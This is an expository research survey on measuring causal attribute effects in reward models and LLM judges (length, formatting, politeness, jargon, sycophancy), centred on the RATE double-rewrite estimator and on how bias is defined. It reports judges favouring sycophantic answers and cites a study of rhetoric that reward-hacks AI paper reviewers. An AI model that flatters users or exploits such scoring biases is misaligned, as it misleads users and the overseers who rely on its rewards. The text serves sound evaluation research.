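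The same instruction can also produce different changes depending on who carries it out. *Causal Inference* describes two surgical trials with identical patients and protocols. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, surgeons are assigned without regard to risk, and many high-risk patients die. Two rewriters could differ in the same way if one added facts wherever it could and the other always added pleasantries.

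A stricter instruction would help, for example "restate each sentence once in different words and add no facts". The drawback, which *Causal Inference* points out for obesity, is that once researchers specify how people gain the weight, they are studying the effect of that procedure. This seems acceptable in an audit of a reward model, because an auditor can write one instruction for each way of changing length and report the effects separately, or call them all the effect of length if they turn out to be about equal. Fein and colleagues, for instance, used wordier mathematics answers, so their results show the effect of wordiness, and extra steps of reasoning might have had a different effect.

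### Copied, concise and detailed answers

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of changing the length of GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 was also the judge, and its ordinary answers were the baseline, with a win rate of 50% by construction. In the copy-paste condition, each answer appeared three times in a row, a fully specified change that needs no rewriter. These tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons, as did long answers that GPT-4 was asked to fill with trivia and tangents. But GPT-4 won 65.8% of comparisons when asked for detailed answers and 16.0% when asked for concise ones.

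For this judge, then, added length can raise or lower the win rate depending on which words are added, as the second premise requires. The result also depends on the judge. Copied answers did much better when the small Llama 3 8B judged them, while the larger Llama 3 70B gave results consistent with GPT-4's.

Hu and colleagues explain their results by splitting the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, as annotator $e$ sees it, into two parts:

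$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and they define it as independent of length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which in general is the average uncertainty about one thing that remains when another is known:

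$$H(Z\mid X)=-\sum_{x,z}p(x,z)\log p(z\mid x)$$

A second copy of a paragraph is almost entirely predictable from the first, so it adds words but almost no entropy. That makes entropy a better measure of content than word count. But entropy measures unpredictability, and an unpredictable text can be false, irrelevant or useless to the user. For example, "Boil the egg for ninety minutes" is more surprising than the correct instruction, and a string of random letters is more surprising than either.

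The split between desirability and information is a useful way to think about length, but the experiments test it only weakly because they don't measure desirability on its own. When copied answers lose, Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to lower desirability. When they asked GPT-4 for longer answers, average entropy rose at every step, and the win rate against its ordinary answers climbed from 20.7% for answers of up to 200 words to 71.2% for answers of 600 to 800 words. It then fell to 67.0% for answers of 800 to 1,000 words, which they also attribute to lower desirability. If desirability can explain any result that information doesn't, no win rate could count against the theory.

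Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten public reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The researchers present this as evidence of length bias. But by their own account, detailed answers also contain more information, so these scores don't isolate the effect of length.

### Comparing answers of equal length

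AdapAlpaca, a proposed benchmark, compares answers of similar length instead of lengthening any of them. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. To test this method, 25 people who work with language models judged GPT-4's answers against both the ordinary baseline and the matched references.

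| Request to GPT-4 | People, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled win rate with people's votes against the ordinary baseline, find gaps of 24, 7 and 17 points, and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This is not a fair test, because the correction estimates how a model would do if the answers were equally long. People's votes against length-matched references are a better comparison, and with them the gaps fall to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The length-controlled win rate is closer still to the judge's verdicts on matched answers, within about 1 point in each row.

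Matching doesn't isolate length completely. Concise answers still lost about 70% of their matched comparisons, although the same model wrote both answers. Asking for brevity may have changed more than length, or the matching may have been too loose. References in the shortest band averaged 146 words, yet a 50-word answer would still count as a match.

A matched comparison also doesn't measure whether a model chose a suitable length. In one example, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive, and a model rambled for more than 500 words. GPT-4 chose this answer over a much shorter one, while people chose the shorter one. When the alternative was about as long, GPT-4 and people agreed. But the user probably didn't want 500 words from either model, and the matched comparison can't show that.

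Matching is more informative about a change in training. Hu and colleagues compared versions of the TÜLU 2 models before and after training on preference pairs, which made their answers longer. For the largest model, the win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline and by 7.0 against references of matched length, so most of the gain remained after matching.

### Politeness, agreement and helpfulness

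Politeness is easier to change alone than length is. "Please boil the egg for ten minutes" and "Just boil the egg for ten minutes" have the same number of words and give the same instructions. Some polite wording affects other attributes, though. "You might perhaps like to boil the egg for about ten minutes" also makes the advice sound less certain. An auditor measuring the effect of politeness should therefore ask the rewriter to use polite words and not to hedge.

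Agreement with the user is harder to isolate because it depends on the prompt as well as the response. If a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, an answer can agree or be correct, but not both, so we can't vary agreement while holding correctness fixed. We can instead change what the user believes and keep the same two answers. Suppose a correct answer earns $c$ points, agreement earns $s$, and each prompt has its own arbitrary offset.

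| | User believes Canberra | User believes Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: "The capital is Canberra" | $f_1+c+s$ | $f_2+c$ |
| Answer: "The capital is Sydney" | $f_1$ | $f_2+s$ |

The correct answer leads by $c+s$ in the first column and by $c-s$ in the second. The offsets cancel within each column, and half the difference between the two leads is $s$. If the leads are 5 points and 1 point, agreement adds 2 points and correctness adds 3. This assumes that agreement adds the same amount to right and wrong answers.

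In this example, the correct answer still scores higher when the user believes Sydney, even though the reward model gives 2 points for agreement. A comparison between agreeing and correcting answers, like the one by Shapira and colleagues, measures the combined effect of agreement and error. It can show that the reward for agreement outweighs the reward for correctness on a prompt, but it can miss a smaller bonus for agreement. On questions of taste, where neither answer is wrong, the auditor can vary agreement without also changing correctness.

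Some attributes don't apply to every response. When Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of neutral questions, a question about folding clothes to the same size became one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". They recommend using only datasets in which the target attribute is well defined throughout.

Helpfulness raises a different problem because it consists largely of other attributes. In HelpSteer, a dataset used by Reber and colleagues, people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An analyst might want to measure the effect of helpfulness with the other four held fixed. Holding verbosity fixed makes sense, since a helpful answer can be short, but correctness and coherence are a large part of what makes an answer helpful. Two answers that are equally correct and coherent can differ in helpfulness only in what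 is left, such as how well they address the user's situation.

This differs from the direct effects in the previous section. When sex affects hiring through qualifications, a researcher can hold qualifications fixed and still compare men with women. Correctness is part of helpfulness rather than a separate consequence of it, so holding it fixed removes part of the treatment. Reber and colleagues' definition largely avoids this problem, because their examples of what should stay the same when helpfulness changes are writing style, sentiment and topic. Correctness and completeness are therefore free to change, so helpfulness, like length, comes in several versions. A rewriter told only to make the egg reply more helpful could add the time for a soft yolk, explain how to peel the egg or warn that large eggs take longer, and each might change the score by a different amount.

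## Estimating the effect with imperfect rewrites

A language model that rewrites a response to change one attribute usually changes other things too. Reber and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scores a review with typos at −7.6. The rewriter removes the target attribute, which is unrelated to spelling, and also corrects the typos. The new version scores −5.6. The score with the attribute minus the score without it is

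$$-7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0$$

so the attribute seems to cost two points, when really the typos did. Now the rewriter puts the attribute back. The third version has the attribute again but no typos, and it also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives

$$-5.6-(-5.6)=0$$

This is the idea behind RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). Nikolaos Ignatiadis originally suggested rewriting twice to the researchers as a check on the rewriter, since a perfect rewriter would return every response to its original score.

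### From one response to three averages

Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be the rewriter's version of response $y$ with the attribute, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ its version without it. The dataset has $n_1$ responses with the attribute and $n_0$ without it, according to labels from people or a classifier. For each response that has the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. The average difference in score estimates the ATT:

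$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{w=1}\Big[R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)\Big]$$

For each response that lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it, which gives the ATU:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}}=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{w=0}\Big[R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

The ATE weights the two by the size of their groups:

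$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}}=\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}}+\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}}$$

None of these formulas includes the original response's score. A single-rewrite estimate uses that score in place of the second rewrite's, so the two estimates differ by the gap between those two scores.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language answers to questions, with scores from a public reward model called ArmoRM. The target attribute is length and the rewriter is GPT-4o. Averaging the printed scores gives these estimates:

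| | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Four long answers (ATT) | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Four short answers (ATU) | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| All eight (ATE) | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few to establish the effect of length, but they show the error in an estimate based on single rewrites. After two rewrites, the short answers are short again but score 0.025 points higher on average than the originals. This gain is large, since ArmoRM's scores for all these texts lie between about 0.08 and 0.17. Comparing the originals with their single rewrites counts it as an effect of length.

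For another answer, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, the two methods give effects with opposite signs. The original has about 70 words and scores 0.113, the lengthened version has 117 words and scores 0.127, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened has 56 words and scores 0.138. The single rewrite, which compares the lengthened version with the original, gives an effect of +0.013. The double rewrite, which compares it with the shortened version, gives −0.011. The second rewrite made the answer shorter than the original, so the double rewrite compares texts that differ by about 60 words instead of 45.

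### Why the unwanted changes cancel

To prove that the method works, Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a response into the target attribute $W$, the properties $Z$ that rewriting doesn't change, and the properties $\xi$ that it may change. Topic and language belong to $Z$, since GPT-4o won't translate an English review into Korean when it makes the review more positive. Spelling, formatting and word choice belong to $\xi$.

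The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that every rewrite draws $\xi$ afresh from a single distribution, which depends on the rewriter but not on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. For GPT-4o, this would be a typical GPT-4o style. The second is that $\xi$ adds to the reward without interacting with anything else in the response:

$$R=A(x,w,z)+B(x,\xi)$$

Take a response that has the attribute. Let $\xi'$ be the off-target properties after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ those after the second. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

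$$\begin{aligned}
&A(x,1,z)+\mathbb{E}[B(x,\xi'')]-A(x,0,z)-\mathbb{E}[B(x,\xi')]\\
&\qquad=A(x,1,z)-A(x,0,z)
\end{aligned}$$

because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution. The true effect compares two versions that both keep the original's $\xi$, so $B$ cancels there as well and the same quantity remains. The argument for responses that lack the attribute is a mirror image.

By the theorem, all three estimates are unbiased, and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses halves it. The theorem also requires that scores are bounded and that the responses are independent draws from one population that includes responses with and without the attribute. The analyst does not have to list what $\xi$ contains, as a regression would require.

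The second rewrite adds random noise, because each pair now contains two draws of $\xi$ instead of one, but this matters little in a large sample. If the noise in each rewrite had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the two draws together would contribute a standard error of about 0.007 points to an average over 9,000 responses.

We can also write down what happens if the first assumption fails. Let $b_1$ be the average amount that $\xi$ contributes to the score after a rewrite that adds the attribute, and $b_0$ the average after one that removes it. Let $o_1$ and $o_0$ be the averages for the original responses with and without the attribute. If the true effect is $\tau$ throughout, the estimates approach

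| | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| ATT | $\tau+(o_1-b_0)$ | $\tau+(b_1-b_0)$ |
| ATU | $\tau+(b_1-o_0)$ | $\tau+(b_1-b_0)$ |

Rewriting nearly always changes more than the target attribute, which biases the single-rewrite estimate. The double-rewrite estimate is biased only if those other changes differ between the two directions of rewriting.

The single-rewrite ATE can still be correct by chance. Suppose half the reviews had the attribute, and every original review had typos that lowered its score by two points and that rewriting fixed. The single-rewrite ATT would be two points too low and the ATU two points too high, so the errors would cancel in the ATE. If only the reviews with the attribute had typos, the ATE would be one point too low.

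### When the two directions leave different traces

The double rewrite fails in this invented example. A reward model adds 0.2 points for extra length and 1.0 for a few extra facts. A short answer scores 3.0. The rewriter lengthens it by adding facts, which raises the score to 4.2, then shortens it by deleting those facts, which returns the score to 3.0. The double rewrite gives an estimate of $4.2-3.0=1.2$, six times the true effect of 0.2. In the notation above, $b_1-b_0=1.0$.

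Length is especially prone to this error. A rewriter can correct spelling whether it makes a review more positive or more negative, but it has to add content to lengthen an answer and remove content to shorten one, so the unwanted changes tend to be opposite. An auditor who counts the added facts as part of the treatment could accept 1.2 as a total effect, but shouldn't describe it as the effect of length with everything else fixed.

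The original check on the rewriter doesn't detect this problem. In the illustration, the answer's score returned to exactly 3.0 points, as it would have with a perfect rewriter. Reber and colleagues print a similar example among their samples for sentiment. The original response lists what a degree in criminal justice can do for a graduate, and scores 0.107. To make it negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree is "unable to" do these things, and the score fell to 0.039. The second rewrite made the list positive again and scored 0.109. The single and double rewrites give similar estimates of the effect, 0.068 and 0.070, but both include whatever ArmoRM subtracts for a false answer.

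A subtler error arises when the original review fits one sentiment better than the other. One reviewer wrote that, out of kindness, they gave a film a 2 instead of a 1 because it was the worst of its kind. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating of 2, so the positive version contradicts itself. The second rewrite restored "worst", which removed the contradiction. The positive version scored 0.078 and the final negative one 0.084, so positive sentiment appears to lower the score, but the contradiction may account for some or all of the difference.

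The estimate can also be wrong if the first rewrite leaves some errors, such as typos, for the second to correct. Suppose the first rewrite had corrected only three quarters of the typos in the opening example, for a score of −6.1, and the second had corrected the rest, for −5.6. The double rewrite would then give an effect of +0.5 instead of 0. For a review that started without the attribute, the same incomplete correction would give −0.5.

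*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), which studies language models that review scientific papers, avoids that last problem with a different design. For each of six rhetorical dimensions, a rewriter produced a stronger and a weaker version directly from the same original paper, for a total of 2,880 rewritten manuscripts. Both versions have been through the rewriter once, so comparing them wouldn't mix a first rewrite with a second. But if strengthening a paper's claims also adds content and weakening them removes it, this design has the same bias as RATE.

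### When the rewriter's style changes the effect

The second assumption fails if a reward model values the target attribute differently in polished and unpolished prose. In this invented example, length adds 0.2 points to a casual answer but 0.8 to a polished one:

| | Casual | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Long | 3.2 | 4.3 |

An analyst starts with a short, casual answer, for which the true effect of length is 0.2. GPT-4o polishes whatever it rewrites. The single rewrite compares a long, polished version with the original answer and gives 1.3. The double rewrite compares long and short versions that are both polished and gives 0.8. This is closer to 0.2, but it is the correct effect for polished answers, and the dataset consists of casual ones.

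This matters most for human-written datasets such as ELI5 and IMDB film reviews. A policy in training mostly produces text that resembles a rewriter's output, so an effect measured on polished prose may be more relevant to the policy than to the dataset. The analyst should still state which kind of text the estimate describes.

Interactions between the target attribute and the properties in $Z$ do not bias the estimate. In the earlier worked example, length added a point to a response with good content and subtracted half a point from one with poor content. RATE would average these effects correctly, as long as the rewriter did not change the content.

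### Rewrites that fail or can't be undone

The formulas also assume that the rewriter changes the attribute when asked. If a share $f$ of responses come back unchanged from both rewrites, each contributes a difference of zero, and the estimate shrinks to $(1-f)\tau$. One response in the printed helpfulness samples scores 0.15391 in all three versions, and the visible parts of the text are identical. Reber and colleagues warn that language models with safety training tend to avoid making a text less helpful.

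When a rewriter makes a response unhelpful, it may remove information that it can't recover. One user asked for a numbered list of hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response named five. GPT-4o's unhelpful version was a single sentence that named none. When asked to make that version helpful again, GPT-4o added a cheerful phrase but still named no songs. The original scores 0.102, the unhelpful version 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 if we compare the unhelpful version with the original, and 0.009 if we compare it with the second rewrite. The first estimate is probably more accurate here, because the second rewrite lacks most of what made the original helpful.

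In this case, the researchers gave the rewriter only the response, not the user's prompt. They acknowledge that this could be a problem for helpfulness, which depends on what the user wanted. In another sample, the first rewrite reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking", and the second rewrite included a question about what help the user needed with pills.

Seven of the eight short samples for helpfulness start from helpful responses. Over those seven, the single-rewrite effect averages 0.038 and the double-rewrite effect averages almost exactly zero. These samples can't establish the average for the whole dataset, but they are a good reason not to assume that a second rewrite always improves the estimate. The second rewrite may be harder for helpfulness because restoring a deleted song list, unlike restoring a more positive adjective, requires knowledge.

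### Experiments with a known or expected answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in settings where they had reason to expect a particular result. One test estimates how much starting with a vowel changes a film review's score. The effect should be almost zero. In the printed samples, though, reviews that start with a vowel contain scrambled words such as "moive" and "ealry", so typos are a confounder.

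Four of these samples begin with a vowel. The single rewrite gives an average effect of −0.018, because GPT-4o corrected some of the scrambled words, while the double rewrite gives 0.0001. The theory predicts this result, but two of the four first rewrites still begin with a vowel (in one, "Up until" became "Until"). For those two reviews, the double rewrite would have given a value near zero even if starting with a vowel had strongly affected the reward. A test with a true effect of zero can't distinguish a method that removes the bias from one that barely changes the attribute.

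The next experiment used a sentiment classifier, built on the small language model DistilBERT, as the reward model. The classifier is very accurate, so lengthening a review should barely affect how positive the classifier rates it. The researchers selected 9,148 film reviews, half of them positive and half long, and varied the share of positive reviews that were long from half to all. When all the positive reviews were long, all the negative ones were short.

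If length has no effect, we can work out what the naive estimate should be. Let $q$ be the share of positive reviews that are long, and let $\Delta$ be the average score of positive reviews minus that of negative ones. Then

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}\to q\Delta-(1-q)\Delta=(2q-1)\Delta$$

The naive estimate is zero when $q=0.5$, half of $\Delta$ when $q=0.75$, and all of $\Delta$ when $q=1$. In the experiment, the naive estimate rose steeply with the correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. At the highest correlation, the data contain no short positive reviews and no long negative ones, so a regression could not have separated the effect of length from that of sentiment. RATE doesn't need these combinations in the data, because the rewriter generates them.

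This is good evidence that rewriting removes confounding by sentiment. It doesn't test for the error caused when lengthening a response also adds valuable facts, because a sentiment classifier's score doesn't go up for added facts.

The third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer. The researchers strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity by increasing the share of complex responses that were helpful from 50% to 100% and reducing the share of simple responses that were helpful from 50% to zero. They didn't know the true effect but expected it to be positive and constant. The naive estimate rose as the correlation grew. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

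A constant estimate may still be wrong. If the second rewrite regularly failed to restore helpful content, as with the songs, the double-rewrite estimate could be too low by a similar amount at every level of correlation. The true effect might also vary with the correlation, because the mix of responses changes. If helpfulness raised the reward more in complex responses than in simple ones, the ATT should rise as more of the helpful responses became complex.

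### Three public reward models and the question of length

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to ArmoRM and two other public reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 and one from the company NCSOFT. NCSOFT had designed its model to reduce several suspected biases of FsfairX, including length bias. The researchers estimated the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment. Because the models' scores have different scales, they expressed each effect as Cohen's $d$, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation.

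For FsfairX, RATE found an effect of length, but the naive estimate was clearly larger. NCSOFT's model had lost this effect but penalized complexity, apparently as a side effect. ArmoRM had little length effect and no complexity penalty. An auditor who checked only length would have missed this difference between the two newer models.

Reber and colleagues suggest, based on the gap for FsfairX, that earlier evaluations may have overreported its length bias because they picked up non-causal correlations. If the same is true of other reward models, much of the length bias reported in the literature could be an artefact of naive evaluation.

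The possible bias in RATE could strengthen or weaken this argument, depending on what GPT-4o adds when it lengthens an answer. If it adds useful facts, RATE overstates the effect of length, and the true effect for FsfairX is even smaller than the estimate. But GPT-4o can also add filler, as it did when it changed "easing that stress" to "engaging in an action that helps to ease that stress". A reward model that penalizes such filler might still reward the kind of length found in ordinary answers.

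The gap may also arise because the naive estimate compares naturally long answers with naturally short ones, while RATE compares texts whose lengths differ only by the amount the rewriter added or removed. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points per hundred words, and nothing confounds length. If the long answers in a dataset average 220 words more than the short ones, the naive estimate is 0.22 points. If the rewriter changes the length by an average of 60 words, RATE's estimate is 0.06 points. Dividing each estimate by the corresponding average difference in length would make them comparable, since both would then be 0.1 points per hundred words.

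The suggestion is therefore based on one clear comparison, with one reward model and one rewriter. It doesn't cover the older Llama-7B reward models of Singhal and colleagues, whose scores followed length much more closely than their training labels did. Some of their experiments also changed the training data, and experiments of that kind don't depend on the naive estimate.

Fein and colleagues later found Spearman correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score on RewardBench 2, in three reward models that, by their account, had been trained to have no length bias. These correlations don't settle whether the models reward length itself, because better responses on that benchmark may be longer. Fein and colleagues' experiment with wordier mathematics answers also suggests that padding can lower the score a newer reward model gives, even if longer responses score higher across a benchmark.

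### Instructions, cost and the choice of rewriter

The instructions in RATE were short but took some trial and error. When a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so the researchers added an instruction not to answer such questions.

Rewriting costs little. Reber and colleagues used a GPT-4o model from August 2024 through OpenAI's discounted batch service and paid about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. An auditor could afford to repeat the whole procedure with a second rewriter. If the two estimates differed by much more than their sampling error, at least one rewriter would be changing something the other wasn't.

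Because RATE works with yes-or-no attributes, length again needs a cut-off. But an instruction to make an answer longer doesn't include the cut-off, so a 40-word answer might grow to 80 words and still count as short. The estimate then describes the effect of GPT-4o's usual lengthening, however the dataset defines "short" and "long". Recording the length of both rewrites shows how much the length changed.

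If the judge compares two answers, the analyst presents both rewritten versions together. The published formulas always put the version with the attribute first. Some judges favor an answer because of its position, so it would be wise to run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

### Checking the rewrites

A check on a double rewrite should compare the first rewrite with the second, because only their scores enter the estimate. Both can differ from the original in spelling or tone, as long as they differ in the same way. An auditor measuring length could count the factual claims in each rewrite. If the longer one regularly has more, the first assumption has failed.

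Evidence from another method suggests that rewriters handle adding an attribute differently from removing one. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to add a described behavior to the lower-scoring response of a pair and remove it from the higher-scoring one. For 50 pairs, two language models then graded from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite made the intended change and preserved everything else.

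| Method and judge | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Plain instruction, GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| With marked passages, GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| With marked passages, GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Rewrites made with a plain instruction were noticeably worse at removing a behavior than at adding one. The gap shrank when a language model first confirmed that the behavior distinguished the two responses and quoted the passages to edit. These grades don't directly measure the error in RATE, because adding and removing started from different responses, and the reward model need not score a poor rewrite higher or lower than a good one. Still, they make it risky to assume that errors are the same in both directions.

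Small edits can have side effects too. In one example from He and colleagues, the rewriter had to add the source of a two-word answer, "FM system". It wrote "According to the statement, FM systems", which also corrected the answer to the plural, and the score rose by 1.2 points. We can't tell from these two scores how much of the gain came from the plural.

A language model can grade thousands of rewrites, but it can also approve bad ones. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a study of how precisely language models follow requests to rewrite a text, used a language model to compare each rewrite with the original, in random order. A person then saw both texts with the model's decision and rationale, and could overrule it. This review was mainly meant to catch bad rewrites that the model had approved. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025),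 which used the double rewrite to test for several biases, also collected people's preferences between the rewritten versions.

Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that every edit to a text combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording, so a model's reaction means little until we know how it reacts to harmless edits. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

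This objection is weaker for RATE's averages. A rate of changed answers counts every change, whatever its direction, so random sensitivity to wording always increases it. RATE averages signed differences, so if harmless rewording raises half the scores by one point and lowers the rest by one point, it adds nothing to the average.

The objection does apply to individual pairs. A wide spread of differences could mean that an attribute helps some responses and harms others, or only that the reward model is sensitive to wording. To tell these apart, an auditor can have the rewriter paraphrase the same responses without changing the target attribute, and see how much the scores vary. Yang and colleagues make the paraphrase change the same share of words as the targeted edit, since larger edits tend to change the output more. With this baseline, they still found a small but clear gender bias in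 a test on occupational biographies.

Smaller effects require more accurate rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, treats accidental changes as error terms and requires only that they be small relative to the intended change. By that standard, a rewriter whose two directions differ by 0.05 points is accurate enough to measure an effect of 1 point but not one of 0.05. Adding responses reduces random error but not the difference between directions, so a narrow confidence interval around a RATE estimate doesn't rule out such a difference.

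## When an effect counts as a bias

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model scores an answer one point higher when the same content is formatted as a list instead of a paragraph. Whether developers should correct this depends on how large they think the effect should be, and researchers have used three standards to judge that.

Under a zero-effect standard, any effect is a bias if the attribute has no bearing on how well a response does its task. By the definition in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a judge is biased if its verdicts change systematically with tone, verbosity or formatting while task-related quality stays fixed.

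Under a correctness standard, an effect is a bias only if it can make a worse answer beat a better one. An early definition of verbosity bias comes close to this standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines the bias as a judge favoring longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate.

Under a human standard, an attribute should affect the reward model as much as it affects people. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this standard, under which a reward model also fails if it ignores something people care about.

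For example, someone asks how to change a bicycle tire, and readers choose numbered steps over a paragraph with the same content 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a one-point lead. The table gives a verdict on each of four hypothetical reward models.

| Points for a list | Points for correctness | Zero-effect standard | Correctness standard | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
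| 0 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1 | 3 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 3 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 1 | 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

No reward model can pass all three, because readers themselves respond to the format. In the last row, wrong instructions in a list score half a point higher than correct ones in a paragraph, although the model gives lists exactly the same bonus as readers do. Reducing that bonus would help, but the more serious fault is that the model adds so little to the score for correctness.

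### Formatting that readers prefer

Some developers want formatting to affect the reward. Under the annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, an answer is better if suitable paragraphs, lists or tables make it more readable. Annotators may use length only to choose between answers that are otherwise tied, although irrelevant detail counts against an answer's clarity. A reward model that follows these guidelines should reward suitable formatting, but its reward for length should be too small to outweigh any real difference in quality.

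Votes on Compar:IA, a chat arena run by the French government, also suggest that readers like formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and four other kinds of formatting. Controlling for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11%. The same additional controls reduced the figure for lists from 6.6% to 1.7%, which was no longer statistically significant.

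These figures are correlations. Bold text may sway readers regardless of the content, or clear structure may be part of what makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment could distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice can change rankings a lot. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th by raw votes and first after an adjustment for length and formatting. Comparisons with outside tests of ability didn't settle which ranking was better. In the researchers' own analysis, adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks, but every confidence interval included zero.

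### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran an experiment that arena votes can't replace. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena users. Testing sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, for which a vague answer is plainly worse.

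GPT-4o answered each question and used RATE's double rewrite to make two versions of the answer. Four public reward models scored both versions, and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged them side by side. Three people also voted on each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice.

Let $y_i^+$ be the version of answer $i$ with more of the attribute and $y_i^-$ the version with less. Skew is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model prefers $y_i^+$:

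$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+)>r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. It can't be smaller than the gap between the model's skew and people's skew, but it can be much larger. If the model and the human majority each choose the flattering answer on half the pairs, but never on the same pair, their skews match and the model's miscalibration is 100%.

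The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the verbose version in 60.1%. Averaged over the five attributes, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The conflict rate exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness.

List structure had the largest skew of the five faults, so it was the worst under the zero-effect standard. It was the mildest under the human standard, with miscalibration of about 13%, because people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models favored sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but the language-model judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for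 people.

The researchers also correlated the difference in each attribute with the choice between the two versions. The correlations averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

A proportion from 100 pairs is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, since

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}\approx 0.098$$

The true skew for length could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Averaging four reward models reduces this uncertainty only a little, because all four scored the same 100 pairs. The 26-point gap between reward models and people is too large to be sampling error, but a 5-point gap could easily be.

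### Consistent choices and strong preferences

Skew ignores the size of the difference in scores, so it can be misleading to compare a reward model's skew with people's. Suppose each person has a 65% chance of choosing the structured version of any answer, and a reward model learns this preference perfectly. It scores the structured version 0.62 points higher every time, so its skew is 100%. A majority of three people would choose that version only about 72% of the time. The reward model would seem to exaggerate the human preference, even though its scores predict each vote as well as possible.

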